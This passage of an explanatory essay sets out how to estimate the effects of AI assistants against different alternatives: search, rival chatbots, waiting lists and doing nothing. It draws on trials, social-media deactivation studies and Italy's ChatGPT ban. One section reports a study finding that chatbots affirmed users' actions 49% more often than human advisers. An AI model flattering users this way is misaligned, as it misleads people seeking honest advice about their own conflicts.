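
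The hypothetical figure depends on the assumption that the 200 would have averaged 56 if they had stayed with A. Nobody observes that score, so researchers would have to estimate it with a model. ICH doubts that regulators would often need to know how patients would have fared if they had continued treatment despite an adverse reaction. It might be more useful to ask what would have happened if B had not existed, but some of the 200 would then have stopped using assistants altogether.

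A composite strategy counts leaving in distress as a bad outcome. In the example, the 20% who leave A count as failures, and nobody who stays with A finishes above the cut-off. In the control group, the 8% who finish above the cut-off count as failures. The strategy assumes that leaving in distress is as serious as finishing with a high score, and that researchers know why people left. The control group also has one fewer way to fail, because its members have no assistant to leave. The strategy would be fairer in a trial of A against B.

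The while-on-treatment figure uses the 200 leavers' last score before they left, which averaged 45. It makes A look slightly beneficial because it omits the further rise to 50. This strategy assumes that outcomes after leaving don't matter. That might be reasonable for counting upsetting replies, but not for distress or lost skills, which can persist. ICH calls for particular care when people leave one group more often than the other.

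The principal-stratum strategy restricts the question to people who would stay with A if assigned to it. Researchers can see who stays in the A group, but they can't see who in the control group would have stayed, so they need further assumptions to compare the same kind of people in both groups. ICH suggests a trial could begin with a run-in period, in which everyone tries the treatment and only those who tolerate it go on to randomization. With an assistant, the run-in might change people's habits or mood before randomization.

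ICH recommends publishing more information alongside some of these figures. A treatment-policy estimate could come with the share of people who switched, and a principal-stratum estimate with the share of people it covers. Readers of the invented trial would then learn that the estimate of A's 2-point benefit excludes one person in five.

### Why loyal users give the wrong answer

Dropping the people who switched and comparing the rest of the A group with the whole control group can get the direction of A's effect wrong. In the invented trial, the 800 who stayed average 28 and the control group averages 32, so A appears to reduce distress by 4 points, even though its average effect on everyone assigned to it was a slight increase.

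Only 2 of the 4 points are a benefit to the people who stayed. The other 2 appear because the researchers removed the more vulnerable people from the A group but left their counterparts in the control group, and adding participants would not fix this.

Removing switchers from both groups doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In a trial of A against B, people might leave A because it upset them and B because it bored them. ICH warns that people who stop one treatment often differ from those who stop the other. Comparing the remaining participants would mix the effects of the assistants with differences between the people.

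The bias can also make an assistant look worse than it is. If lonely people stop using A once they have made friends, its long-term users will disproportionately be people who are still lonely. Researchers need to know why people stopped using an assistant before they can guess the direction of the bias.

Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. They attribute this to habit and familiarity. But respondents rated only assistants they had used in the past six months, so the ratings left out people who started with ChatGPT and gave it up before that period. People who had already left one assistant may also have been harder to please.

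### What a developer's own logs leave out

A developer can record how often people use its assistant, which model answered and what people asked, but these records do not cover the same people's use of rival assistants. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 people to 712,930 submissions those people had made to paid online studies, and found help from ChatGPT in 1% of the submissions. But 76.5% of the donors said they used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had not collected those histories, so the share of submissions made with help from any assistant could have been higher.

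They also couldn't confirm whether people had put ChatGPT's answers into their submissions. A developer has the same difficulty. If a student asks for an essay, the log contains the essay but doesn't show whether she handed it in, rewrote it or compared it with another assistant's. It also doesn't include her score on a later test taken without AI.

Switching is also hard to distinguish from stopping. When an account's conversations end, the user may have moved to B, made friends, lost interest or opened a new account. A developer that studies only accounts active for a full year will exclude all of these users, repeating the mistake of analysing only loyal ones.

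When people use a model through another company's product, the model's developer may not know which requests come from the same person. The developer could then mistake one person for several, or several people for one.

Outside researchers can ask users for their data instead of asking the company. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the conversation histories of 300 people, who obtained them from OpenAI through their right of access under European data protection law. A study of people who use several assistants could ask each participant for their history from every assistant, then test the participants and ask those who had stopped using an assistant why they stopped.

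People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, the 237 who donated their chats had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than non-donors. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, but the accuracy of that adjustment depends on the accuracy of the model.

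## What experiments find when chatbots are compared with different alternatives

Several experiments have compared the same chatbot, or similar ones, with more than one alternative. Their results vary with the alternative, much as the scores in the invented example do. Most of the experiments used models released before 2025, which developers have since replaced, so their figures are not estimates of how today's assistants affect people.

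The experiments also average effects over all participants, including people who would never choose to use a chatbot. A next-best effect averages over an assistant's own users, who may respond differently.

### Political facts with a chatbot, a search engine or nothing

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two survey experiments, one about US crime rates and one about vaccine safety, with nationally representative samples. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, to use Google or to have no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than the group without help, but about as much as the Google users. According to Tappin, ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so both results describe older models.

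These experiments estimate ChatGPT's effect relative to two of the alternatives defined earlier, no digital help and search. The effect also depended on the outcome measured. ChatGPT users understood the material they had researched better than Google users did, but the two groups did not differ substantively in how much they learned.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that repeated the comparison with more recent models. The researchers randomly assigned 584 people to research political issues with a chatbot and 563 to do so with a search engine. They also randomly assigned each chatbot user to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. Each participant researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19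 policy). Before and after, participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements.

Doing research helped people tell true statements from false ones, with an average effect of 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The effect was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine (interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

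The "nothing" condition differs between the two studies. Taylor and Richey's control group was a separate set of people who had no help. Luettgau and colleagues compared the topics each person researched with the topics the same person did not research. If reading about immigration also taught someone about criminal justice, that comparison would understate the effect of research.

The British search group represents search without AI, but Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now add AI summaries. They also did not study the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web. Both sides of the comparison have therefore changed. The trial estimated how 2024 chatbots, compared with AI-free search, affected beliefs measured right after one short session.

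### Why "not distinguishable" is not "equal"

The title of the British paper contains the words "as effectively as", and the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the paper's authors work, told the public that chatbot users became more knowledgeable "to roughly the same extent" as search users. The trial did not establish this, because a study that detects no difference may have been too small to detect one.

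The interval around the estimate helps distinguish these possibilities because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. To show that two options are equivalent, researchers first decide which differences are too small to matter. The interval must then contain only those differences.

Luettgau and colleagues set the equivalence zone at −0.05 to 0.05, but their interval, −0.09 to 0.13, extends past both ends. They treat this as further support for "no difference". An equivalence test supports that conclusion only when the whole interval lies inside the zone, so their result leaves the question open.

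The average effect of research was 0.26. The data are consistent with chatbots teaching people less than search by about a third of that effect, or more than search by half of it. Fitting the interval inside the zone would have taken roughly 5,500 participants if the estimate had been exactly zero, and about 15,000 if it had stayed at 0.02.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that a statistical model without terms for chatbots predicted people's answers about as well as one with them. That is a reason to prefer the simpler model for prediction, but a small real difference could easily produce the same result.

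Even at the lower end of the interval, people who used chatbots would have learned a good deal more than people who did not research the topic at all. The trial is therefore evidence against the fear that chatbots leave voters worse informed than doing no research, at least for the topics and models tested.

An average difference near zero can also hide differences between groups. The preprint *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* compared a custom-built chatbot with sources such as Google News. It reports that the chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

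### Depth of learning and expert sources

A chatbot can do as well as search on one measure of learning and worse on another. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven studies by Melumad and Jin Ho Yun with more than 10,000 participants. People who relied on a language model's summary of a topic tended to gain shallower knowledge than people who used a standard Google search.

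This need not contradict the British trial. Someone can learn from a chatbot that a claim about immigration is false without learning much else about immigration. Both studies compare a chatbot with search, but they measure different outcomes, so anyone reporting that chatbots are "as good as search for learning" would have to specify which outcome was measured.

Students can also study from books and notes. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with the material than a control group using traditional study methods, but did worse on a test of it. A researcher relying only on the students' self-reports would have misjudged whether ChatGPT helped or hurt their test performance.

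Chatbots compare less favorably with material that experts wrote. Tappin cites a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with information from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Chatbot users ended up with beliefs at least as accurate as those of people given the expert information in some experiments, and less accurate in others.

He also cites a study of fact-checks. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, 2,159 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw traditional ones. Tappin reports that ChatGPT's checks, from GPT-3.5, helped people tell true headlines from false ones less than checks that human researchers had written following best practice. The group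 that could choose is closest to ordinary life, and its results show the effect of offering fact-checks, which may differ from the effect of reading them.

### Loneliness compared with a stranger, YouTube and doing nothing

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2024)* gives the clearest comparison of one chatbot with several alternatives. In April 2023, 601 people recruited online each spent 15 minutes on one activity. Some chatted with a companion built on GPT-3, a model that is now outdated. Others chatted with a stranger, watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. They rated their loneliness before and after, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

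| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change | Chatbot's change minus this change (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | +0.4 (−6.3 to 7.0) |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 (−8.4 to 1.0) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | −11.7 (−16.5 to −6.8) |

The paper gives the means and a significance test for each group's change, and the last column is calculated from these. The chatbot looks very helpful compared with doing nothing. It makes no detectable difference compared with a stranger, but the interval is wide enough that either could be better by about as much as the full before-and-after change in the chatbot group.

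The authors conclude that only another person reduced loneliness as much as the chatbot did, and that YouTube did not reduce it. The change with the chatbot was statistically significant, while the change with YouTube narrowly missed significance. But that doesn't show that the two changes differ, and the interval for the difference between them includes zero.

Part of the large gap between using a chatbot and doing nothing arose because the control group got lonelier. Few people would choose to sit alone for a quarter of an hour without a phone, a pet or another person if their chatbot were unavailable. YouTube is a more realistic alternative. The researchers chose it after asking 42 people how they used technology to cope with loneliness. Social media and YouTube were the most popular answers, and nobody mentioned an AI companion.

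There are two serious reservations about the results in the table. First, the authors dropped 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension check, most of them on a question about what they had been asked, which had confusingly similar answer options. They report that the results held when they included these people. Tappin criticises dropping people based on questions asked after the treatment, because it can bias the comparison between groups. Second, participants assigned to talk to a stranger who could not find a partner within a minute were moved to a group that talked to a chatbot posing as a human, so chance alone did not decide who ended up in the stranger group.

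A later experiment in the same paper ran for a week in April 2024 with GPT-4, also an older model now. One group talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session, while the control group only filled in a short daily survey. After their sessions, chatbot users were about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group on average, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days. The control group spent those 15 minutes as they normally would, which is closer to ordinary non-use than sitting in silence.

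The timing of the measurement matters, though, because the researchers questioned chatbot users immediately after a friendly chat and the control group at no particular moment. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day among chatbot users and 1.4 in the control group. The experiment is therefore evidence for a brief drop in loneliness after each conversation, but it gives no sign of a benefit that builds up from day to day. More chatbot users than controls dropped out (23% against 14%), although the researchers ran several checks on whether this affected the result.

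Tappin describes another experiment by the same team, in which talking to GPT-4 reduced loneliness compared with writing in a journal. None of the experiments he describes compared a chatbot with time spent with friends or family. For many people that is the most important comparison, and a chatbot could easily do worse in it.

### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a chatbot that experts trained to treat mental illness. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, describes the trial that made it well known. Heinz and colleagues spent about a month studying 210 patients with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms of all three improved significantly among patients who used Therabot, compared with patients on a waiting list for it.

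Critics objected to the waiting list because being on one may make people worse. Tappin suggests it is stressful to know you could be getting treatment and aren't. People who expect Therabot in a month may also put off looking for other help. In either case, the control group would do worse than people who had never heard of the trial, so the trial would overstate Therabot's benefit over no treatment.

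Suppose that average symptom scores fall by 8 points with Therabot, 2 on the waiting list, 4 among people left alone, and 8 with a human therapist (these numbers are invented). Therabot's benefit is then 6 points compared with the waiting list, 4 compared with being left alone, and zero compared with a human therapist. The trial could estimate only the benefit compared with the waiting list. The university's press release and much of the news coverage nevertheless implied that Therabot rivalled human therapy, which the trial had not tested.

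The objection applies more to how the result is interpreted than to the design. Human therapists are scarce, and some patients would wait months for one if they didn't have Therabot. For them, a waiting list reasonably approximates the next-best alternative, although waiting for a therapist may feel different from waiting for an app. A health service would need to know what share of patients are in that position and what the rest would do without Therabot.

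The results also depend on who takes part. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most trials of therapy chatbots study people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety and often exclude the most severe cases. Even a trial comparing chatbots with human therapists would provide little evidence about patients in crisis if it excluded them.

These differences make it risky to average the results of such trials. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, covers 23 sets of studies. Some compared a chatbot with a waiting list, others with leaflets or similar information, and others with a different chatbot. The review lists the comparison for each study separately. A single pooled figure would average the answers to different questions,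 and adding more waiting-list trials would raise it even if no chatbot had improved.

### Comparing one chatbot with another version of itself

The study of flattery in *Science*, described earlier, compared two versions of a chatbot that people consulted about conflicts in their own lives. It also compared chatbots' responses with humans', but didn't measure how those responses affected users. Chatbots available in mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the human comparison group, mostly anonymous people on Reddit and advice columnists. The two results together don't show that chatbots make people less willing to apologise than they would otherwise be. Showing that would require a group who took the same conflicts to a friend, or kept them to themselves, and then answered the same questions.

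A flattering chatbot may also affect one outcome without affecting another. In separate experiments with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed either to flatter users by supporting their existing views or to argue for a particular view. The difference in how much people learned about political facts was 0.03, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.12. As before, failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists.

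When a trial compares two versions of a chatbot, participants may not be able to tell which one they have, in which case their hopes for AI should affect both groups equally. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week trial from late 2023 of Woebot, a self-help chatbot. The researchers gave 81 people a version with generative AI and 79 people a version that followed fixed rules, and neither the participants nor the staff were supposed to know who had which. It is much harder to hide from people that they are using a chatbot at all. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, only 37% of those who talked to the chatbot posing as a human believed that they were talking to a person. Participants' hopes for AI are therefore usually more likely to bias comparisons with non-use.

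Persuasion experiments show how much of a chatbot's effect can remain when people read a fixed message instead of having a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a fixed AI-written message, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%.

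These percentages imply that the fixed messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points, and conversation by about 10. A campaign therefore gains about 10 points by using a chatbot if it would otherwise have reached nobody, and about 3 if it would have sent the same people an AI-written leaflet. AI wrote the leaflet too, so the 3 points are the effect of conversation, not of AI. Tappin, who has worked on some of this research, adds that evidence is mixed on whether recent chatbots persuade people more than video advertisements do.

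### Laboratory biology with and without language models

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the most carefully controlled comparison of chatbots with search. In it, 153 beginners spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory, using harmless materials to attempt tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 could also use models from three companies.

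The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%.

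The trial had too few successes to give a precise answer. When they planned it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a rise of 21.6 percentage points and slightly more than a doubling. The interval they obtained excludes a rise that large in percentage points but includes a doubling. The result therefore rules out a large increase in the number of beginners who succeed, but not a large proportional increase from a very low rate.

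Other outcomes leaned towards a benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Participants with models also got further through the steps of most tasks. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Overall, the trial suggests that models probably help somewhat.

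Because the 77 participants had all three companies' models, the trial does not show what any one model adds. Suppose that 7% of beginners succeeded with the internet alone, 25% with the internet and any one company's models, and 27% with the internet and two or three companies' models. The trial would find a gain of 20 percentage points. But if one company withdrew its models, beginners would use the other two and 27% would still succeed.

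A trial that gave people only one company's models would not solve this problem. In the same example, it would measure a gain of 18 points, because participants could not turn to a rival. That figure would be right if the company had no competitors, but it is much too high for the effect of withdrawing the company's models today. To find the next-best effect, researchers would have to give the control group every tool except that company's models.

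Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so they were not quite the models the public could use. They also warn that the result may not apply to newer models or more experienced users. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

The participants' own opinions were a poor guide to these results. Between the second and eighth weeks, the internet-only group grew more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models grew less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

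### Few trials compare named assistants

A person choosing between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini needs a trial that randomly assigns people to each and measures outcomes in those people rather than the quality of the answers. Very few such trials exist, but the British knowledge trial comes close. It randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o (192 people), Claude 3.5 (211) or Mistral (181), and Luettgau and colleagues found the same general pattern with all three. However, the trial's interval for chatbots against search was already too wide to show equivalence, and an interval comparing Claude with GPT-4o would be about 1.7 times as wide.

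*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a small trial with a more useful design. It assigned people to an AI therapy app, ChatGPT or a control group, so researchers can estimate both the effect of choosing the app over ChatGPT and the effect of using either one at all. The authors believe it is the first trial to compare two generative chatbots with a control group. However, many participants dropped out, and the authors acknowledge that they would need a larger sample to detect smaller effects.

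Sample size probably explains much of this shortage. In the invented example, students scored 10 points lower on the writing test with assistant A than with no digital help, but only 1 point lower than with assistant B. If scores typically vary by 15 points from student to student, a trial needs about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect. For the 1-point effect it needs about 3,500 in each group, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

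Such a trial would also have to keep 7,000 people on their assigned assistants for six months while both developers changed their products.

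## Field studies that could isolate one assistant

An assistant's effect on someone's writing may take months to appear, so researchers have to follow people in daily life. They can assign people to a particular assistant, pay them to give one up, make one cheaper or easier to access, or wait for an event such as a ban, and each design estimates a different effect.

### Assigning people to a named assistant

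Researchers recruit people who are willing to use either assistant A or assistant B, divide them at random, ask each group to use only its assigned assistant, and test everyone at the end. If people comply, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates the competitor-relative effect, E[Y(A) − Y(B)]. If many people use other tools, the difference estimates the effect of being asked to use A instead of B, which will usually be smaller.

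*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that came close to this design. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT in different configurations, and the researchers looked for effects on loneliness, socializing and dependence. The trial compared only versions of ChatGPT, but replacing one of them with Claude or Gemini would let it compare rival products.

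People who are attached to one assistant may refuse to be assigned one at random, so the result would mostly apply to people who don't much mind which one they use. The design also assigns B to people who would go back to a search engine if they didn't have A.

### Paying people to give one up

To estimate the next-best effect, researchers can recruit A's regular users, ask who would give it up for a set payment, and randomly assign those who agree to keep or lose A. Those who lose it can choose any replacement, so the difference in scores between the groups is A's next-best effect for people who accept the payment.

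Economists have run several trials like this on social media. The largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Because both groups went through deactivation, the process itself was less likely to explain any difference between them.

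The people who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The figure for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Both are next-best effects, because most of the time people had spent on Facebook, and all of the time they had spent on Instagram, went to other apps on their phones. The trial therefore gives little evidence about what would happen to people who put their phones away.

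Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid people to use social media less rather than stop. For four weeks in 2023, half of the participants received $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook (or Instagram, in a parallel trial). Facebook use in the paid group fell from about 70 minutes a day to about 30. In the control group it rose to about 80, perhaps because a dashboard made people more aware of the app. A before-and-after comparison of the paid group alone would have put the payment's effect at about 40 minutes a day, instead of the 50 found by comparing it with the control group.

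Because they tracked every app on the participants' phones, Goodman and colleagues could calculate diversion shares directly:

diversion share to k = (extra time on k) ÷ (time given up on Facebook),

where both amounts are differences between the paid group and the control group. The researchers had worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in an antitrust case. Meta's defence was that it competes with many other uses of people's time, so the results suited their client, although Meta did not fund the paper.

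Two smaller trials restricted the apps themselves. *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2022) used parental-control software to switch off Instagram or YouTube on people's phones. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (Collis and Eggers, 2022) asked students to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat combined. Software blocked the apps at the limit unless a student turned it off.

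| Trial | Restriction | People in the trial | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook or Instagram account off for six weeks | 19,857 and 15,585 | Other phone apps: most of the Facebook time, all of the Instagram time |
| Goodman and colleagues | Payment to use Facebook or Instagram less for four weeks | 3,500 and 2,768 | Off the phone: 39% of the Facebook time, 29% of the Instagram time |
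| Aridor | Instagram or YouTube off on phones for one or two weeks | 374 | Off the phone: 82% of the Instagram time, 93% of the YouTube time |
| Collis and Eggers | Three apps capped together for about ten weeks | 122 | Messaging, with no fall in total time on devices |

People often moved to products that looked different from the one they had lost. In Goodman and colleagues' trial, games took up a larger share of the time people had spent on Facebook than any other kind of app, and YouTube took up the largest share of the time they had spent on Instagram. Aridor (2025) concludes in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, the published version of his study, that researchers who choose substitutes by their features may pick the wrong ones. Researchers studying assistants should likewise not assume that ChatGPT's users would all move to another chatbot.

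The estimated share of Instagram time that went off the phone was zero in Allcott and colleagues' trial, 29% in Goodman and colleagues' and 82% in Aridor's. Aridor's 95% interval runs from 26% to 94%, so his result is compatible with Goodman and colleagues' 29% but not with zero. In those two trials, time "off the phone" can include time on a computer. The trials also differed in participants and year, and Allcott and colleagues ran theirs during a pandemic. Because the results vary this much for a single app, researchers studying an assistant should measure substitution in their own trial.

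They should also measure it with software. Some of the same researchers ran an earlier Facebook trial that relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time, and those reports did not clearly show the shift to other apps.

A short trial can also miss alternatives that take time to find. In the first week without YouTube on their phones, Aridor's participants spent 3.5 more minutes a day on newly installed apps than the control group did. One participant wrote about having to discover which other apps offered similar content. Someone who loses A for a week may put off the work, but six months would give them time to learn to use B.

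### Blocking one product or several

Because Collis and Eggers capped three apps together, a student who reached the limit could not move from Instagram to Snapchat. Participants in Goodman and colleagues' trial could switch between apps, and they spent 16% of the time freed from Instagram on Facebook and Snapchat. They spent only 6% of the time freed from Facebook on Instagram and Snapchat. Blocking only Facebook and blocking all three apps may therefore have fairly similar effects on how Facebook users spend their time.

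The difference is probably larger for assistants, because they can do many of the same jobs. In the invented example, 60% of A's users would move to B without it, and A's next-best effect was minus 4.1 points. If researchers also blocked B, that 60% might divide between search and working alone in the same five-to-three ratio as the others. A's users score 8 points lower than they would with a search engine and 10 lower than they would working alone, so the difference between keeping and losing both assistants would then be minus 8.75 points for them. Reporting this as the effect of A would overstate its next-best effect by a factor of about two.

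Unlike a ban, trials like these also leave everyone else's access unchanged. Goodman and colleagues cite a study by Bursztyn and co-authors in which the value people placed on other social apps rose more when everyone lost TikTok than when only they did. This difference matters less for assistants because people mostly use them alone, though colleagues who share documents or prompts may want to switch to a new assistant together.

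### Offering free access or changing a default

Researchers who can't take A away from people can use an encouragement design, which makes A more attractive to some of them at random. They might give a random half of a group a free subscription to A, or randomly choose which assistant opens by default on a new phone. Everyone can still choose whether to use A.

Suppose a free subscription raises the share of people who use A from 30% to 50%, and the group offered it scores 0.82 points lower on the writing test. If the offer can affect scores only by getting people to use A, and it deters nobody from using A, then the whole difference comes from the 20% of people who use A only because of the offer. Dividing 0.82 by 20% gives an average drop of 4.1 points for them.

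This is a next-best effect for people who would use A only if it were free. It is useful to a developer considering a free tier. But a regulator considering a ban needs the effect on everyone who uses A now. That includes the 30% who would have used it without the offer, whose results don't enter the calculation.

A free subscription can also violate the condition that makes the division valid. Some of the 30% would have used A's free version, and the offer gives them the paid one. If the paid version has a different effect on their writing, the calculation will attribute that difference to the 20%.

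Changing the default assistant affects a different set of people. If a phone maker replaces B with A, most of those who switch will have been using B because it was already there. The result will be close to the competitor-relative effect, but only for people who accept the default, since a programmer who chose B carefully will switch back to it.

### Finding out what the offer replaced

As in the Head Start trial, the average effect on the 20% does not show A's separate effects compared with B, with a search engine and with working alone. Economists have found two kinds of extra data that help separate these effects.

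To isolate one assistant's effect, a field study can use data on each person's second choice. Kirkeboen, Leuven and Mogstad (2016) did this in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection* with applicants to higher education in Norway, who rank the courses they want. An applicant just above the admission threshold for a course gets in, and one just below it goes to a course further down their list. Because the lists show what each applicant would have studied instead, the researchers could estimate, for example, how studying one field rather than another affected earnings among people who had ranked the two first and second.

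Researchers studying assistants could ask people what they would use without A, and estimate A's effect separately for those who name B, a search engine, or nothing. They have to ask before the lottery, because afterwards they can see what people without A switched to, but not what people who kept A would have used instead.

If people wrongly predict what they would do without A, the estimates will mix the separate effects. Suppose that 30% of those who say they would work alone would really use B. The estimate for this group would be 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−1) = −7.3, instead of −10. Researchers can see how common such mistakes are from the tracked behaviour of the people who lose A.

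The other kind of data comes from separate pushes towards different options. *Community Colleges and Upward Mobility* (Mountjoy, 2022) examines whether two-year colleges in Texas help their students. The effect could differ between students who would otherwise have skipped college and those who would otherwise have gone straight to a four-year college. Mountjoy used the distance to the nearest two-year college as one push and the distance to the nearest four-year college as another, which let him estimate the two effects separately.

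A simplified version shows why a second push helps. Suppose that researchers test two offers of A. One is a discount advertised to B's subscribers, and 80% of the people it moves would otherwise have used B, while 20% would have worked alone. The other puts A in a word processor, and the proportions are reversed. The first offer has an average effect of minus 2.8 on the people it moves and the second minus 8.2. Writing x for A's effect compared with B and y for its effect compared with working alone,

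0.8x + 0.2y = −2.8 and 0.2x + 0.8y = −8.2,

which gives x = −1 and y = −10.

This works only if x and y are the same for both offers. They may not be, since B's subscribers who respond to a discount may be professionals who write all day, while people who find A in their word processor may write two letters a month. Mountjoy needed a narrower condition, that students on the borderline between the two kinds of college are alike whichever distance decides their choice. That seems easier to believe, but the data cannot prove either condition.

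### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and Italians regained access in late April. A national ban resembles an order a regulator might consider, because everyone loses the same assistant at once while its rivals remain available. Studying a ban therefore comes closer than a trial to measuring the next-best effect of a market-wide withdrawal.

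*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the change in activity in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed as it did in the other countries.

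Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of programmers' output, although Italian users resolved fewer of the problems logged in their projects. Output rose among less experienced users. For the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day than they would otherwise have been, and the effect then shrank. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they could not correct. The researchers note that it might also have been distracting them.

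Their first analysis of the same ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian programmers were less likely to release software in the first two working days after the ban, and then recovered. The later paper, which replaces it, uses broader measures of output and separates users by experience. So even the direction of the effect seems to depend on how output is measured and which programmers are included.

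The ban was also too short to show much about skill. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four working days before the ban began with four afterwards, stopping at the Easter holiday. *Beyond Code* (2025), which looks at skill acquisition as well as productivity, compares weekly activity in Italy with activity in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. But the ban lasted only a few weeks, so it might have done little to reverse a habit that took months to form.

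Many Italians could also get around the ban by hiding their location. Searches for virtual private networks and use of the Tor network, which both do this, jumped. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore describe their estimates as a lower bound. They also did not know which programmers had used ChatGPT before the ban. If 30% had used it and half of those evaded the ban, only 15% lost access. A 4-point effect on each of them would change the national average by 0.6 points.

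Rival tools stayed available during the ban, which helps isolate the banned assistant's effect. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code, was unaffected, and Kreitmeir and Raschky report that Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, were also accessible. But both had launched only weeks earlier, so few Italians were probably familiar with them. The same ban today would probably send many more people to a rival, and its effect could be different.

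News about the ban may have had its own effects. A regulator had just told the country that a chatbot was mishandling personal data, which could have made some people wary of every chatbot. To check for other disturbances, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter in 2022. They found little effect in either case, which makes ordinary seasonal patterns an unlikely explanation. But these checks can't separate the loss of ChatGPT from the publicity around it.

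### Outages, withdrawals and releases

An outage usually comes without warning, so people can't prepare for it. But most outages last hours, and someone with an essay due on Friday can wait until the evening. Aridor suggests using outages to study substitution if they last long enough. His example is October 4, 2021, when Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger failed together. A study of that day would have measured the effect of losing all four products, including some of the most obvious alternatives to Instagram.

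Assistants that rent computers from the same cloud company could fail together. Even if only A fails, its users may overload B. Studies of how ChatGPT outages affected users seem to be rare, and such studies could hardly detect a change in skill. An outage is more useful for measuring hourly diversion shares, if researchers are already tracking a panel of people across products when it happens.

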